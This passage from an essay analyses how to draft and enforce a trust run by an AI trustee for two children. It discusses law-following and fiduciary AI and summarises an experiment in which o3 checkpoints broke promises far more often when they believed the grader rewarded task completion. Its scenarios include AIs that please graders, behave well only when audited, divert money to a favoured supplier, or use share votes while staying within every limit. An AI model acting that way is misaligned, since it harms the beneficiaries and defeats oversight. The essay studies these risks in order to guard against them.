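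The trust instrument should therefore name one party that is responsible for the whole result and can stop any payment. In the experiment, the safety lead could also rewrite other agents' work. In a trust, that much power would make that party the obvious target for capture, so it would be safer to let the party block payments but not make them.

### A trustee that treats its duties as binding

The alternative to all these limits is to build a trustee that does not want to get around them.

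In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested looking at the law as a "bad man" would, caring only about what the courts will do to him. Becker's calculating offender thinks in much the same way. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected that many people take an "internal point of view", using legal rules to judge their own and other people's conduct, not merely to predict punishment. Kolt thinks this attitude could be a solution where sanctions fail. An AI that had it might also respect a rule's purpose instead of looking for a loophole in the wording, as a bad man would.

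In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want the law to require something close to this. They contrast a law-following AI with an "AI henchman", a loyal system that breaks the law whenever it expects its owner to benefit and get away with it. In high-stakes settings, anyone who wanted to deploy an AI would first have to show that it followed the law. The AI would not need to have Hart's attitude in any deep sense, as long as its designers could make it act as if it did. They think the case is strongest for AIs that exercise government power, and are unsure when other AIs should face the same requirement.

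A requirement to obey the law suits trustees well because the law already requires them to be loyal to their beneficiaries. For most agents, loyalty and obedience to the law can conflict, as when an employer orders a fraud. A law-following trustee could not divert the beneficiaries' money to its favourite supplier. It would also refuse to evade tax for them, which a trustee that was only loyal might do.

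However, a law-following trustee would still have to interpret the word "benefit", and would follow a badly drafted instrument as faithfully as a good one. The law may also have gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI does them with superhuman speed or scale. If copies of one AI ran thousands of trusts and all sold the same shares in the same second, they could crash the price even if each sale, considered alone, was prudent for its trust.

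Legal standards could also help tell an AI what its beneficiaries want. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) imagines a client who tells an AI adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, and the adviser takes enormous risks. A later version, told to maximise her chance of a comfortable sum, leaves her with assets that are worth a fortune on paper but would lose their value if she sold them. No list of instructions could cover every such case, so Nay suggests telling the AI to act as a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to put another person's interests first. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) likewise describes broad duties of loyalty and care as a way to fill the gaps in contracts that nobody could write in full.

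Nay tested whether models understood fiduciary duties, using questions drawn from US court opinions. OpenAI's latest model at the time got 78% right and its predecessor 73%, while a model from 2020 got 27%, which was worse than guessing. Today's models are far more capable, so understanding is unlikely to be the main obstacle now. But a high score doesn't show that a model would fulfill these duties, since a dishonest lawyer would also do well on such a test.

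Scholars also disagree about whether an AI can have a duty at all. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* (Rhee, 2026), which is about AI managers of companies, argues that nothing should run a business unless the law can subject it to duties and hold it to account. Like Brown, Rhee treats legal personhood as a precondition. O'Keefe and colleagues think it would be enough for the AI to understand the law and adjust its behaviour. They write that a knife is not to blame for a stabbing, but if it could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

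For a trust, both sides are partly right, because a trustee's duty sets out how the trustee must behave and also gives the beneficiaries someone to sue. An AI without legal personhood might be able to behave as the duty requires, but the defendant has to be a person or company with money. As safeguards, Rhee proposes writing fiduciary duties into a contract, reserving some decisions for the owners, monitoring the AI and keeping the power to remove it. A company's owners can do these things themselves, but the siblings are 12 and 15, so their grandfather has to arrange for someone to do them for them.

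The same question arises if the AI is never formally appointed, as in Murphy's plan to put a company in charge and have its manager obey the AI. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that whether an AI owes fiduciary duties depends on how its makers design and market it, how it presents itself, and how much people rely on it. On that view, an AI could help create the duty by telling the mother that it would always put her children first.

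### Why passing a test may not show loyalty

The grandfather will want evidence that the AI is loyal before he signs. He could ask for it to be tested in thousands of simulated trusts where it has the chance to cheat. But an AI that has learned to please whoever is grading it would pass as easily as a loyal one. If half the candidates are loyal and half only please their graders, and both kinds pass every test, a candidate that has passed 10,000 tests still has only a 50% chance of being loyal.

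Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart, at least in some models. They took versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during training, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

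For a version from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the later model's honesty on this task depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. The researchers found that this dependence also grew during training on coding tasks unrelated to honesty, such as choosing between single and double quotation marks.

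These versions were never meant for the public, and safety training might have changed the result. But the experiment shows how a trustee could have a spotless record for the wrong reason.

A settlor could ask for a similar test before appointing an AI. The developer would train one copy to believe that the court's auditor compares computing prices, and another to believe that nobody does. If only the second copy overpaid, the AI's honesty depended on the audit. The test requires access to the model's inner workings, so an independent laboratory would probably have to run it. Someone would also have to repeat it for every new version. It detects only differences the testers think to look for, and a superhuman AI might recognise that the training documents were invented and behave well in both copies. Højmark and colleagues chose to change the models' beliefs through training partly because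 capable models can treat a preference stated openly in their instructions as a test.

### Is enforcement either needless or useless?

A sceptic might think the grandfather is wasting his time on all these clauses, because enforcing the trust is unnecessary if the AI is loyal and impossible if it is disloyal and far more capable than everyone else. On this view, he should spend his money on finding a loyal AI and nothing on courts.

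This is nearly true of a perfectly loyal trustee that never makes mistakes, and of a completely disloyal one that no one can catch. But even if no one could catch a disloyal AI, a spending cap that the bank enforces would limit the damage, unless the AI could also defeat the bank. A real trustee could easily fall between the two extremes.

A loyal AI can still make honest mistakes. If it misjudged the market for computing, it would want to be told and would willingly hand over the invoices. Enforcement would cost little and probably work, since nobody would be trying to defeat it.

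Even if the AI that the grandfather tests in 2026 is loyal, its developer may replace it several times before the younger child turns 18, and its successors may be less loyal. A loyal trustee would have good reason to help set up checks on its successors, and the best time to ask for that help is at the start, when the evidence of its loyalty is recent.

Partial loyalty may be the most important case, because weak enforcement can be enough for a trustee that is mostly loyal. Suppose the AI values a dollar of growth for the supplier at one dollar, but counts each dollar the siblings lose as a cost of 80 cents. Diverting $5 million is then worth only $1 million to it. At an 8.4% chance of being held to account, a sanction of about $12 million would deter it, compared with about $60 million for an AI that did not care about the siblings. If a cap also limited the overpayment to $1 million, a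 sanction of about $2.4 million would be enough.

The AI that pleases its graders is another example. It is not loyal, but checking it helps because it behaves well when it believes that someone will check. However, it aims at whatever the checker rewards. If the court's auditor cared more about tidy paperwork than fair prices, the AI would give the siblings tidy paperwork rather than fair prices.

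The gap in ability may also be limited. A trustee could be much better than any person at investing but only slightly better at deceiving people, and independent monitors might be nearly as capable as the trustee. In the experiments on oversight, checking got gradually harder as the gap grew.

Better AI systems will probably make fewer mistakes and outclass their monitors by more, so the sceptic can reply that these cases will become rarer. But greater ability does not by itself cure drift or partial loyalty, and enforcement can be worth paying for even if the cases in between are not very common. If enforcement costs $500,000 a year and would save the fund $2 million a year in those cases, it pays for itself if there is more than a 25% chance that the AI falls into one of them.

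Enforcement could still do harm if it made the grandfather careless about which AI he chose as trustee. He should choose as carefully as he would if no court could ever help the children.

### Redrafting the siblings' trust

The table shows how he might rewrite the trust before the AI takes office.

| Clause | Failure it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's supplier answers for every breach, careless or not, and posts a $30 million bond | Nobody with money to sue | The family must still prove a breach |
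| A bank holds the assets, makes all payments and keeps its own records | Theft and false accounts | Real invoices at inflated prices |
| The AI may buy only assets that trade on public markets | Payments disguised as investments | The fund misses some good investments |
| Payments to suppliers may not exceed $4 million a year in total | Large overpayments | About $1 million a year |
| Long contracts and any move to another state wait 30 days | Commitments that nobody can undo | The reviewer may see nothing wrong |
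| The AI serves three years, and a tested standby then takes over unless the court reappoints it | Having to prove fault to remove it | The AI may win over the court |
| One independent enforcer is responsible for the whole and can stop any payment | Responsibility that nobody takes | A single target for persuasion |
| The AI must obey removal orders, and must ask the court when the terms are unclear | Honest mistakes and sincere resistance | Nobody can be sure it will comply |
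| A court can tighten any limit at once, but must wait a year to loosen one | Gradual weakening of the terms | Limits may become outdated |

Under these terms, the bank would refuse to pay an $8 million computing bill, and nobody would have to show why the AI had agreed to it. If the AI instead paid $4 million a year for computing worth $3 million, the siblings would lose $6 million over six years, not $30 million. The enforcer could reduce the loss further by getting quotes from other suppliers.

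These protections would cost about 0.9% of the fund each year: about $500,000 for the enforcer, $300,000 for the bond and perhaps $100,000 for the delays. That would reduce a return of 12% to about 11%. If staying in public markets cost another two percentage points, the siblings would earn about 9%, still well above the 6% they could expect from a human trustee. The case for these clauses is weaker for a small fund, because a $500,000 enforcer would use up a tenth of a $5 million trust every year.

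The clauses also cover only the dangers the grandfather has thought of. The fund's shares carry votes, and the AI could use them to press companies to buy their computing from its favourite supplier. No money would leave the fund, every price would be a market price, and the AI would stay within every limit in the table. It would still be breaching its duty of loyalty by using the children's property for its own ends. The grandfather could give the votes to someone else if he thought of this before signing, and a court could do so later if it saw the danger.
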